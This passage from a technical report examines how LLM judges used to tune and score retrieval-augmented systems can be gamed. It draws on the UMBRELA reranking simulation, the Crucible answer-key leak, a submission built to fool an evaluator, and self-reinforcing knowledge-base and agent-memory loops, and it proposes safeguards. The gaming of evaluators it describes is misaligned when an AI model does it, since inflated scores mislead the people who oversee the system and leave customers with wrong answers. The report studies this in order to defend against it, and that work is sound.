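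*GEPA* reports a larger advantage for its own method. The method beat MIPROv2 by more than 10 percent, including a 12 percent gain in accuracy on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also outperformed GRPO, the training method from the faithfulness experiments, with far fewer attempts at each task. But in Singhal and colleagues' tests, GEPA and MIPROv2 performed almost equally well. Wahi's framework paper cites further mixed results, including a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks.

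A less powerful search may also find fewer loopholes. Wahi cites another 2026 study, by Liu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that left the model's weights unchanged. This is encouraging for teams that only change prompts, but the result comes from a single experimental setting.

PrefPO's result without labeled training questions is the most relevant to the retailer, because the LLM judge had to choose between answers without knowing which were correct, as it would with live customer questions. On all nine sets, accuracy was still higher than with the existing prompt without examples. Some of this gain may have come from the instruction "Think step by step before answering", which was in one of PrefPO's two starting prompts.

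On six of the nine sets, the judge did about as well without the answers as with them. On the other three, the lack of answers was costly:

| Problem set | With labeled training questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| Pronouns | 0.818 | 0.677 |

For pronouns, more training questions didn't help the unlabeled version. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't reliably tell which answers were better, which more questions of the same type don't fix. The labeled version needed only 50 training questions and up to 100 more to choose the winner. A support team could write correct answers to that many common questions, but would have to update them whenever a policy changed.

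## Retrieval tuned and scored by the same judge

A team can tune retrieval the way it tunes prompts, by trying many settings and keeping those that score best. The usual scores are faithfulness and context relevance, which is the share of the retrieved text that an LLM judge rates as relevant to the question. Neither score shows whether the retriever missed a page the customer needed.

### What each setting does to the scores

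Teams most often adjust the chunk size, the number of passages, the reranker and query rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the customer's question before the search. Changing any of these can raise a score while making the system worse for the customer.

| Setting | How a change can raise the scores | What the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | Smaller chunks contain less irrelevant text | The exception to a rule, if it falls in another chunk |
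| Number of passages | Fetching fewer drops the weakest matches, and the shorter answer has fewer claims to get wrong | A page that ranks low but matters |
| Query rewriting | A simpler question matches the help pages more closely | Details such as "opened" or "bought on sale" |
| Reranker | Passages that the judge favours move to the top | Passages that the judge undervalues |

The same changes often help, since a model that reads fewer irrelevant passages is less likely to be misled, but the scores don't distinguish changes that help from those that don't.

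Suppose the customer wants to return in-ear headphones that have already been opened. The refund page is short and simple. A separate page on exclusions says, in a paragraph full of conditions, that the retailer doesn't take back opened in-ear headphones unless they are faulty. If the retriever fetches five passages, it finds both pages and three irrelevant ones, and the assistant gets one of the conditions wrong. If it fetches one, it finds only the refund page, which is easy to paraphrase.

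| Measure | Five passages | One passage |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Needed pages fetched | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Retrieving one passage gives the better result on both scores, but the customer mails back headphones that the retailer won't accept. The judge can't penalise the omission because it reads only what the retriever fetched. To fill in the last row, someone has to list the pages needed to answer a set of test questions.

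Four chunk sizes, five passage counts, three rerankers and the choice of whether to rewrite queries make 120 combinations. As with prompts, the more combinations the team tries, the more likely it is to pick one that exploits the judge.

### When the reranker is also the judge

The risk is greater if the retailer uses its LLM judge as the reranker, because the same judge then helps produce the results and scores them, which is circular. Laura Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* illustrates the problem using the example of BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by matching keywords. If a team defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, but that wouldn't make it the perfect ranking system.

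An LLM judge assesses relevance better than BM25 does, so using it as a reranker can improve retrieval, but it can't detect its own mistakes. Suppose the retriever finds 25 candidate passages, five of them relevant, and passes six to the assistant. Before reranking, three of those six are relevant. The judge approves 80 percent of relevant passages and 10 percent of irrelevant ones, so on average it approves four relevant passages and two irrelevant ones from the 25. After reranking, the assistant gets those six.

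| Share of the six passages that are relevant | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| In fact | 50% | 67% |
| According to the same judge | 45% | 100% |
| According to a second judge, equally accurate but with unrelated mistakes | 45% | 57% |

Reranking produces a real gain of 17 percentage points, but the judge's scores rise by 55. The second judge is no more accurate, but its scores rise by 12 points, much closer to the real gain. Two real LLM judges would share some mistakes, so a second one would help less than it does here.

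### The UMBRELA simulation

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) studied this effect with data from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where research groups test search systems on shared tasks. In the 2024 RAG track, each system ranked 100 passages for each of 301 questions. Human assessors judged passages for 27 of the questions. UMBRELA, an LLM judge modelled on a tool from Microsoft's Bing search engine, also judged passages.

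Researchers often compare two rankings of the same systems with Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If people rank three retrieval settings A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

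Upadhyay and colleagues reported a tau of 0.89 between the human and UMBRELA rankings, and concluded that the judge could replace human assessment. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team adopting UMBRELA as a reranker. They reordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's labels, then scored the results twice, once with the human labels and once with the same UMBRELA labels.

| Systems compared | τ before reranking | τ after reranking |
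|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

Reranking consistently improved the systems according to the human labels, but UMBRELA became less accurate at identifying the better system and greatly inflated their scores. With UMBRELA's labels, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

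Among the top 60 systems, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.63, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 8 to 18 percent. Comparing 0.63 with the well-known 0.89 exaggerates the damage, because the two figures cover different sets of systems. Among the top 20, agreement was already poor and fell only slightly. The overall figure had looked good partly because some systems were so weak that any judge could identify them. A team comparing its best few retrieval settings is in the same position as someone comparing the top 20 systems.

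The figure for the top five is based on 27 questions and covers only ten pairs, seven of them in the wrong order. Clarke and Dietz give no error bars. The twelve inflated systems were also nearly equal in quality, so a team that picked the wrong one would have lost at most 0.04, but it would have misjudged its system's quality by much more.

Giving every system the evaluator's exact labels is an extreme case, but Clarke's team had also entered two real systems in the track. One reordered the organisers' standard results with an LLM judge and moved them from ninth to fourth place in the human ranking. The other, a deliberate attempt to fool UMBRELA, pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches and ranked them with GPT-4o, using a prompt from earlier research. It came fifth in UMBRELA's ranking but 28th in the human one, so a system can benefit from the evaluator's biases without having its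 labels.

Rankings can also agree well when labels for individual passages agree poorly, because errors partly cancel out in an average. At TREC a year later, five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance labels. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the best agreed with human assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34. A reranker depends on individual labels, so a high tau is little help in predicting which passages it will move to the top.

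### Crucible and the leaked answer key

Circularity can also arise after retrieval, when a system checks its own sentences with the judge's prompt. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system called Crucible to measure how much a system can gain this way.

The task was to write reports with citations in response to 19 requests, using a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, human assessors had read relevant documents and written an answer key of 10 to 20 factual questions with answers, without help from an LLM. A judge called AutoARGUE then checked whether each sentence of a report answered a question in the key and whether the cited document supported it.

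Crucible writes its own questions and answers from the documents it retrieves. It then extracts sentences that address them and assembles the best into a report. In one variant, the researchers gave it AutoARGUE's prompts so it could delete any sentence the judge would reject. In another, they replaced Crucible's questions with the human answer key.

| What Crucible knew | Effect on AutoARGUE's scores |
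|---|---|
| The prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose by 18 to 20% |
| The answer key | Coverage of the key rose by 44 to 59% |
| The answer key and the judge's prompts | All four measures reached 0.97 to 0.99 |

(The percentages are relative to basic Crucible. The four measures were coverage of the key, facts per sentence, the share of relevant sentences and citation support.)

A complete leak of the answer key is an extreme case, but Crucible reproduced part of the key without seeing it. For a request about lawsuits over a weedkiller, it generated one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer to pay a particular plaintiff. A capable model can therefore guess some of a human-written key from the topic, even if the key is kept secret.

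Dietz and colleagues do not believe the near-perfect scores represent real achievements, but they didn't have people grade the reports systematically. Team members compared two reports on the weedkiller lawsuits, one from basic Crucible and one from the version with inside knowledge, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One member found the citations in the second report more faithful, and the paper recommends that future systems adopt the citation filter.

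The retailer can reasonably follow that recommendation as long as it doesn't also use the filter to measure success. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims and 100 are unsupported. A filter that catches 80 of them leaves 20 among the remaining 920, so the share of unsupported claims falls from 10 to 2.2 percent. If the dashboard uses the same checker, it will show a faithfulness score of 1.00, because the filter has already removed every claim the checker would fail. If a bad prompt later doubles the number of unsupported claims to 200, the dashboard will still show 1.00 even though 4.8 percent of the claims that reach customers are unsupported.

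### The same filter at TREC 2025

The researchers also entered Crucible in several TREC tracks in 2025, with different results. In the RAGTIME track, which scored reports on multilingual news, AutoARGUE produced the early results. In the RAG track, human annotators checked the citations. The table shows figures from the team's own track report, Dietz, Li and colleagues' *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*.

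| Version of Crucible | Citation support in RAGTIME (AutoARGUE) | Citation support in RAG (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from questions and answers, no filter | 0.778 | Not judged |
| Extracts from questions and answers, citation filter | 0.922 | 0.585 |
| Extracts from questions and answers, citation and fact filters | 0.912 | 0.686 |
| Extracts from questions only, citation and fact filters | 0.921 | 0.798 |

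AutoARGUE's scores for the three filtered versions are almost the same, while the human scores range from 0.585 to 0.798. *Insider Knowledge* gives different figures for RAGTIME, in which scores rise from 0.83 to 0.99 after filtering and range from 0.97 to 0.99 across filtered versions. Both sets of figures suggest that once the filter had removed what AutoARGUE would reject, the judge could hardly distinguish the filtered versions.

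The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two tracks used different documents, requests and scoring rules. Annotators also didn't judge any version without the filter, so we can't tell from the human scores whether filtering helped. The scores do show a trade-off that measuring citation support alone would miss. The version with the best-supported citations covered significantly fewer of the expected facts (0.481) than the version that also had the answers to work from (0.541).

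A fairer test would compare both kinds of score on the same reports. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, now publishes AutoARGUE scores for the RAGTIME entries alongside a second set labeled "almost human". *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers needed 25,032 citation judgments, but an error in assigning the work left 7,961 undone. GPT-5 Mini made the missing judgments, so nearly a third of the citation labels behind the "almost human" scores came from an LLM. On a sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81.

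### The co-adaptation spiral

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that these problems will get worse as more developers build judges into their systems. She calls the process a co-adaptation spiral:

1. Researchers find that an LLM judge agrees with people about the systems available at the time.
2. Developers add the judge to their systems as a reranker, filter or source of training data, and the systems really improve.
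3. The systems now resemble the judge, which starts to reward that resemblance as well as quality.
4. Worse systems rise in the rankings, and companies deploy them.

The early steps are well supported. Researchers have repeatedly found high agreement between LLM judges and people, and reranking with UMBRELA improved results under human assessment. The evidence for step 3 comes mainly from the UMBRELA simulation and the Crucible experiments. Step 4 is a prediction, since none of this work identifies a company that deployed a worse system because of circular evaluation.

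Dietz describes a research field in which no single group controls what the others build. A company could go through the same steps much faster, because the engineers who choose the reranker also choose the judge. It can also escape the problem more easily, by banning the dashboard's judge from the live system.

Many suggested remedies try to improve the automatic evaluator with a panel of judges, varied prompts or hidden labels. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter account of the argument, objects that developers can also build any part of such an evaluator into the system. They can train against a panel, and judges from different companies share much of their training text. According to this argument, only human judgment stays outside the loop, because nobody can install it as a reusable component.

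The claim is true of new human judgments but not of recorded ones. Crucible's developers trained a small classifier on the answer keys that people had written for the 2024 task, to pick the questions human assessors would probably ask. In RAGTIME, picking questions this way raised coverage of the new human answer key to 0.331, from 0.267 when picking the most common questions. A reward model is likewise a component built from recorded human preferences, and Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions showed that a system can learn to exploit such a model.

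Human labels therefore offer protection only if the system has not been tuned on them. If the retailer labels 200 answers and then uses them to compare 120 retrieval settings every week, the labels become another target. Dietz's advice allows for this, as she recommends checking the judge against fresh human judgments of current systems in every development cycle.

The same reasoning suggests that an automatic judge can help if the developers can't see or query it. *Insider Knowledge* recommends such blind evaluation. But a hidden judge may still share the system's blind spots, which people are less likely to share.

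### When better retrieval doesn't improve answers

Even an honest retrieval score measures only an intermediate step. Two studies from 2026 found that improving it doesn't necessarily improve the answers.

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system on 947 documents about AI policy and trained its retriever on questions from that field. They used 50 questions to test retrieval and another 300 to test the system's answers. The ranges below cover three ways of training the retriever.

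| Measure | Original retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Share of relevant passages in the top 5 | 0.22 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Share of relevant passages in the top 20 | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Answer accuracy | 0.605 | 0.580 |

(Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. The paper reports answer accuracy for one trained retriever.)

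The language model scored 0.581 without retrieval, so the trained retriever added nothing to accuracy. The drop of 0.025 may be due to chance, as the paper gives no confidence intervals. Whether retrieval improved also depends on how many passages the system uses, because the trained retriever was better at finding the first few relevant passages but returned fewer relevant ones in its top 20.

Some questions concerned policies that weren't yet in the collection. For these, the retriever returned related but outdated documents, and the model used them as evidence for confident wrong answers. The same fault could occur at the retailer if a customer asked about a new trade-in scheme and the retriever found the page for the old one. The passage would look relevant, and the wrong answer would be faithful to it.

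In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) examined whether a better retrieval score would solve the problem. Their score rewarded only relevant passages that also contained evidence for an answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. They used it to choose among 11 retrieval systems from TREC 2025, then tested the choice on topics not used to make it. The figures show the change in the share of essential facts that the answers fully covered, compared with choosing by ordinary relevance, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

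| Prompt for writing the answer | Change according to Qwen | Change according to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Use and cite only the passages | −0.007 (−0.062 to 0.050) | +0.002 (−0.024 to 0.026) |
| The same, plus cover more distinct facts | +0.058 (0.020 to 0.107) | +0.032 (0.007 to 0.059) |

The better score led to better answers only with the second prompt, perhaps because the first didn't make full use of the extra evidence. A team that changes its prompt after tuning retrieval may therefore need to tune retrieval again.

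Neither retrieval score predicted the quality of answers on a new topic. Ghosh and colleagues fitted 60 simple statistical models, and all of them made larger errors than always guessing the average would have. The study covered only 18 topics, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

Another experiment kept the same retriever, but GPT-4.1 filtered out passages it judged to lack evidence, and lower-ranked ones that passed the filter took their place. Human annotators confirmed that this filter kept useful passages better than random removal did, although it also rejected many that people considered useful. Coverage of essential facts rose by 0.029 in Qwen's scores but didn't change in Claude's scores of the same answers. The two judges agreed on whether a topic had improved or worsened in only 8 of 18 cases. Nobody graded the answers by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

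These studies don't show that retrieval scores are useless, and Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing passages by their effect on the answer improved results. This is a reason for the retailer to compare retrieval settings by the finished answers, using the prompt customers will get and questions whose correct answers its staff have written down.

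## Knowledge bases that absorb the system's own answers

Scores can also trigger changes to the documents. DoorDash has specialists review each new help article, but a fully automatic loop could store any answer that scores well. The retriever could then return that answer as evidence when another customer asks something similar.

The outdated help page, for example, still gives a return window of 30 days instead of 14. An answer that repeats this error scores 1.00 for faithfulness, so the loop stores it. When the next customer asks, the retriever finds two texts with the 30-day window, and the new answer also scores 1.00. Even if somebody then corrects the help page, the stored answers still contain the error, and a check for support will pass an assistant that repeats it.

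### What the score misses

| Edit | Trigger | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Store an answer as a new document | A high faithfulness score | Whether the page behind the answer is true |
| Rewrite or remove a passage | Low scores for answers that used it | Whether the passage, the retriever or the model was at fault |
| Add a customer's correction | A comment or a thumbs-down | Whether the customer is right |

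Removing passages by score is most dangerous for pages that are true but hard to summarise. Answers drawn from the retailer's exclusions page score worse than answers drawn from the refund page, because the assistant sometimes gets a condition wrong. A loop that deleted the lowest-scoring passages would delete the exclusions and keep the outdated refund page, and the average score would rise. A model that rewrote the exclusions page to raise its score could do similar damage by leaving out the conditions.

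### A year of stored answers

Suppose the retailer's index has 10,000 entries, 2 percent of them wrong, and the loop stores 1,000 accepted answers a month. Each answer is based on one entry, and the retriever is equally likely to pick any entry. A stored answer is wrong if it is based on a wrong entry. In a further 1 percent of cases, it is wrong because the model makes a mistake that the judge misses.

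If the index has N entries and a share w of them is wrong, the next 1,000 answers include 1,000 × (w + 0.01) wrong ones. The new share is

(Nw + 1,000w + 10) / (N + 1,000) = w + 10 / (N + 1,000)

In the first month, the share of wrong entries rises from 2 to 2.09 percent. The increases get smaller as the index grows, and after a year 608 of the 22,000 entries, or 2.8 percent, are wrong. These are the original 200, 120 new mistakes and 288 answers that repeated an earlier error.

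Measured faithfulness has not changed, because the 288 repeated errors received full marks for matching their sources and the judge misses new mistakes at the same rate as before.

Repetition alone would not raise the share of wrong entries, since answers drawn from an index that is 2 percent wrong are also 2 percent wrong. But it makes errors much harder to remove. If the retailer corrected all 200 original errors at the end of the year, 408 wrong entries would remain, leaving the share almost unchanged at 1.9 percent.

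Real questions also cluster around a few subjects. If 5 percent of the stored answers concern the return window, one refund page that misstates it produces 50 wrong entries a month, or 600 a year.

### Do retrievers prefer generated text?

The calculation assumed that the retriever treats stored answers like any other entry. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues in which retrieval models ranked passages rewritten by a language model above the human originals. Researchers call this source bias.

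Later work suggests that the bias depends on how developers trained the retriever. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with generated versions of the same content. They took the top five results, gave higher positions more weight, and subtracted the generated text's share of the weight from the human text's share. A score of −0.2 means that generated text received 60 percent of the weight.

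The five retrievers trained mainly on labeled search results favoured generated text on all 14 datasets, with results from −0.010 to −0.340, though some of these differences weren't statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models, which a support team is more likely to use, varied widely: BCE favoured human text on 12 datasets, and GTE favoured generated text on 13. When the researchers trained three other retrievers on labeled search results, the preference moved towards generated text in 34 of 42 comparisons.

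Huang and colleagues think the retrievers learn to treat predictable text as relevant. In the training data, passages labeled relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model than the rest, and so does generated text. But the correlation between predictability and retrieval scores was at most 0.033 in magnitude, so predictability can't be the whole explanation. The researchers reduced the bias by choosing more balanced training examples and by removing part of the embedding after training. The retailer could measure the bias by having a model paraphrase 200 help pages and counting how often the retriever ranks the paraphrase above the original.

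The calculation can use a figure from *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), where generated pages made up 67 percent of the document pool but more than 80 percent of the search results. This means a generated page was at least about twice as likely to appear as another page. Some of that advantage may come from the style of the generated pages, which imitated articles written to rank well in search engines.

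| Chance of retrieving a stored answer, compared with an original entry | Wrong entries after a year | New answers that rest on a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 times | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 times | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Both figures start at 2 percent. The preference hardly changes the share of wrong entries, but it affects customers more because the retriever picks from the part of the index where errors are most common. An audit of randomly sampled entries would underestimate the effect on customers.

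Stored answers may also have more influence once the model reads them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that, in simulations, even a single article written by the system can have a disproportionate effect on its response.

### Ten rounds of re-ingestion

Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when a system keeps adding its own output to its document collection. They took 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. In each of ten rounds, five language models answered every question, and the researchers added the answers to the collection without checking them.

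At first, retrieval improved. With BM25 on the TriviaQA dataset, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5 to 82.0 percent. Over the following rounds, that share fell for most retrieval methods, by an average of 21.4 percent on one dataset and 19.4 percent on another. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. Each round added five generated texts per question, so by the tenth round the collection would have held about 50 on each question, enough to fill the top 50 on their own. These texts also addressed the exact question, so ranking them above other texts may have been reasonable.

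More importantly, the accuracy of the final answers stayed about the same. By the last round, the top five results almost always contained the correct answer for questions the models got right, but almost never for questions they got wrong, because the models' own wrong answers had pushed the correct documents down. Fewer than 1 percent of answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between the last rounds. A team that watched average accuracy would have seen a stable system, even though the system had become much less able to correct its mistakes.

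Yu and colleagues found the same combination with generated web pages two years later. Answer accuracy held steady while the sources became less diverse, a state they call "deceptively healthy". Both studies used questions about public facts, which a model can often answer from memory. No model can recall the retailer's return window from memory, so wrong documents could do more damage to answers about it.

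### Errors in an agent's memory

The best recent measurements are of AI agents that save records of past tasks and retrieve them as examples for new ones. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, describes this type of memory as much like RAG over the agent's own history.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared rules for adding and deleting such records. They tested three agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

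| What the agent kept | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that an LLM judge passed | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, minus records that led to low-scoring results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Results that passed a comparison with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus records that led to low-scoring results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

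Storing everything never helped. Storing only what an LLM judge approved nearly doubled accuracy on medical records, but made the driving agent perform worse than storing nothing. Deleting stored records by score helped on all three tasks when the scores were based on known answers, but hurt on two of them when the LLM judge assigned the scores. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to the judge, which had little task-specific knowledge and sometimes caused useful records to be deleted.

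Errors spread because the agents followed their examples closely. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes. The same risk applies when a customer asks a common question, because the index is likely to contain an almost identical question with its old answer.

Many agents also store general lessons that a model has drawn from past tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how an error can persist after the lesson containing it is deleted. The agent follows the lesson and makes a mistake, and a model later draws a new lesson from the record of that task. Deleting the old lesson leaves both the record and the new lesson in place.

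Their alternative is to keep only the records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. They tested this with two models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Model and test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
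| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The results favour discarding, but they don't prove that inherited errors caused the difference. Wang and colleagues traced which lessons had influenced which, and called a lesson suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves. But a lower success rate could simply mean that the agent used the lesson on harder tasks.

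Vetting the lessons with a stronger model gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened them before storage, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved its success rate on WebShop from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. Adding the screened lessons to the method that normally discards lessons reduced its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

### Measuring whether a correction works

Unlike the system's own answers, corrections bring in information from outside the loop. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* proposes two measures of whether corrections work. Correction lag is the time between a correction and the system's consistent use of it. Post-feedback performance is accuracy on differently worded questions that need the same correction.

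The paper tests a simple method called PatchRAG, which stores each correction as a question, an answer and a supporting passage. To decide whether a correction is relevant to a new question, it compares the question with both the stored question and the stored passage:

relevance = λ × similarity to the stored question + (1 − λ) × similarity to the stored passage

The researchers set λ to 0.5. The stored question matters because a correction only helps if the retriever finds it. On the HotpotQA dataset, adding corrections raised the score by 21.0 points when they searched by question alone, but made almost no difference when they searched by passage alone.

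PatchRAG's average score across three datasets rose from 52.6 to 62.3 after the corrections, while the score of a method that retrained the model on the corrections rose from 52.5 to 57.3. Retraining also took longer, and shortening it made the results worse.

The paper also tests bad corrections. In the last four rows of the table, the system had to find the supporting passages itself, which alone lowered the score by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

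| Corrections | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| All right | 49.8 | 83.9 | 53.2 |
| A quarter wrong | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| Half wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Three-quarters wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| One right and one wrong for the same question | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

The paper emphasises that performance declines gradually. But on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two articles, the system did worse with half the corrections wrong than before it received any. The retailer should therefore check customers' corrections before storing them, especially after a policy change, when many customers may still believe the old rule.

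These tests are easier than real use. GPT-4 wrote the corrections from paraphrases of the test questions, so every test question had a matching correction. The system still failed about half of the Natural Questions test. By definition, lag lasts until the system's answers are consistently right, but the experiments measured it only until the system was ready to use the correction. They also did not test whether a correction spoils related answers that were already right, such as when a new rule for headphones appears in answers about laptops.

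### Safeguards

Provenance is a record of where an entry came from. datascale-ai recommends recording the source of every edit, the problem that triggered it, the change itself, its scope and its test results. For a stored answer, the retailer should also record the page it was based on and that page's version. When the page changes, the retailer can find and delete every answer based on it.

This is much simpler with a separate index for stored answers. The assistant can show them to customers but can't use them as evidence for new stored answers, so every answer traces directly to an original page. A separate index also prevents stored answers from pushing the help pages out of the results.

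Expiry dates limit the damage from errors that nobody notices. If the retailer deletes stored answers after three months, a wrong one can't stay in the index indefinitely. Answers about prices or return windows may need a shorter limit.

The most direct safeguard is to check an answer, before storing it, against the original source that the help page summarises, such as the approved returns policy or the rule in the order system. Checking it against the help page again would only repeat the faithfulness test.

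The table applies these safeguards to the retailer's first year, without any preference for generated text.

| Safeguard | Wrong entries after a year | Wrong entries after the team corrects the 200 original errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Stored answers can't serve as evidence | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| The same, and correcting a page deletes the answers based on it | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Stored answers expire after three months | 2.3% | 0.8%, then falling |
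| A source check catches 80% of wrong answers before storage | 1.2% | 0.3% |

A separate index helps little on its own, but combined with provenance it makes corrections far more effective. The source check has the largest effect because it is the only one of these safeguards that stops errors before they enter the index.

Published systems differ in what they check before storing an answer. The system in *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) stores an answer only if the evidence supports it, it credits its sources properly and it adds something new. The system stored 140 documents where unfiltered storage added 500, and its coverage score was 40.58 percent, about twice that of ordinary RAG. But none of these tests would have stopped the first answer that said "30 days".

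*WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses labeled examples to find where retrieval succeeds, then condenses the relevant documents into short entries and adds them to the index. Results improved in every setting tested, by 2.14 percent on average. The method runs once, before the system goes live, so the new entries don't feed a continuing loop.

That study suggests that a team will gain only modestly from repackaging documents it already has. A stored answer that only restates a help page contains no new facts. If the retailer doesn't have the resources to check such an answer, the retailer can discard it and let the assistant write a new one from the page next time.

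## Drift in the judge, the rubric and the traffic

The earlier calculations kept the judge, its rubric and the customers' questions fixed while the retailer changed its assistant. In a live system, these also change, such as when a provider replaces the judge model, someone rewords the rubric, or a sale brings in customers with different questions. An optimiser that compares this week's score with last week's may then keep or reject an edit because of these changes rather than the edit's effect.

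### Telling the causes apart

To separate these causes, the retailer needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers and their human labels. The judge rescores these answers at intervals. Each anchor includes the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Because these never change, a lasting change in the anchor scores must come from the judge or its rubric.

| What changed | Anchor scores | Live scores | Test that settles it |
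|---|---|---|---|
| The judge model | Move, usually overnight | Move at the same time | Score the same answers with both models |
| The rubric | Move on the day of the edit | Move at the same time | Score the same answers with both rubrics and one model |
| The customers' questions | Stay the same | The average moves, but the score for each type of question doesn't | Recalculate the average with last month's mix of questions |
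| The system, which has adapted to the judge | Stay the same | Rise after a release | Have people grade answers from before and after the release |
| The quality of the answers | Stay the same | Move, often after a release | The same, but the human grades move too |

Suppose the assistant scores 0.93 on returns and 0.78 on warranties. If 80 percent of questions are about returns and 20 percent are about warranties, its average is 0.90. If a product recall then raises the share of warranty questions to 40 percent, the average falls to 0.87, even though the assistant handles each type of question as well as before.

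The first test isn't always possible because a provider may retire the old model before the team notices the change, so the retailer should save the judge's score for every anchor.

### Splitting a five-point fall

One Monday, the retailer's average live score falls from 0.91 to 0.86, and the average for its 200 anchors falls from 0.88 to 0.84. If the judge has become harsher by the same amount on every answer, it accounts for about four of the five points:

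−0.05 − (−0.04) = −0.01

The remaining point could come from worse answers, harder questions or chance. Suppose the retailer scores 1,000 live answers a week, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference between two weekly averages then has a standard error of 0.011. The anchors are the same answers both times, so only changes in their scores add noise. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, their average also has a standard error of 0.011.

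Scores on the anchors fell by nearly four standard errors, so the judge has almost certainly changed. The remaining one-point drop has a standard error of 0.015, too large to tell whether the answers got worse.

In a closed loop, the same change could make the optimiser reject a good edit. If the optimiser compares a new prompt's score from Monday with the old prompt's score from Friday, the new prompt is at a four-point disadvantage. The retailer can avoid this by having the current judge score both prompts on the same day.

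### Testing the anchors continuously

If the retailer tests the anchors for a change after every new score, it will sooner or later find a "significant" one by chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a method that limits these false alarms:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchors, and the team keeps them out of all other work.
2. The judge scores every anchor once. The average gap between its scores and the human labels is the baseline.
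3. After every fifth live answer, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
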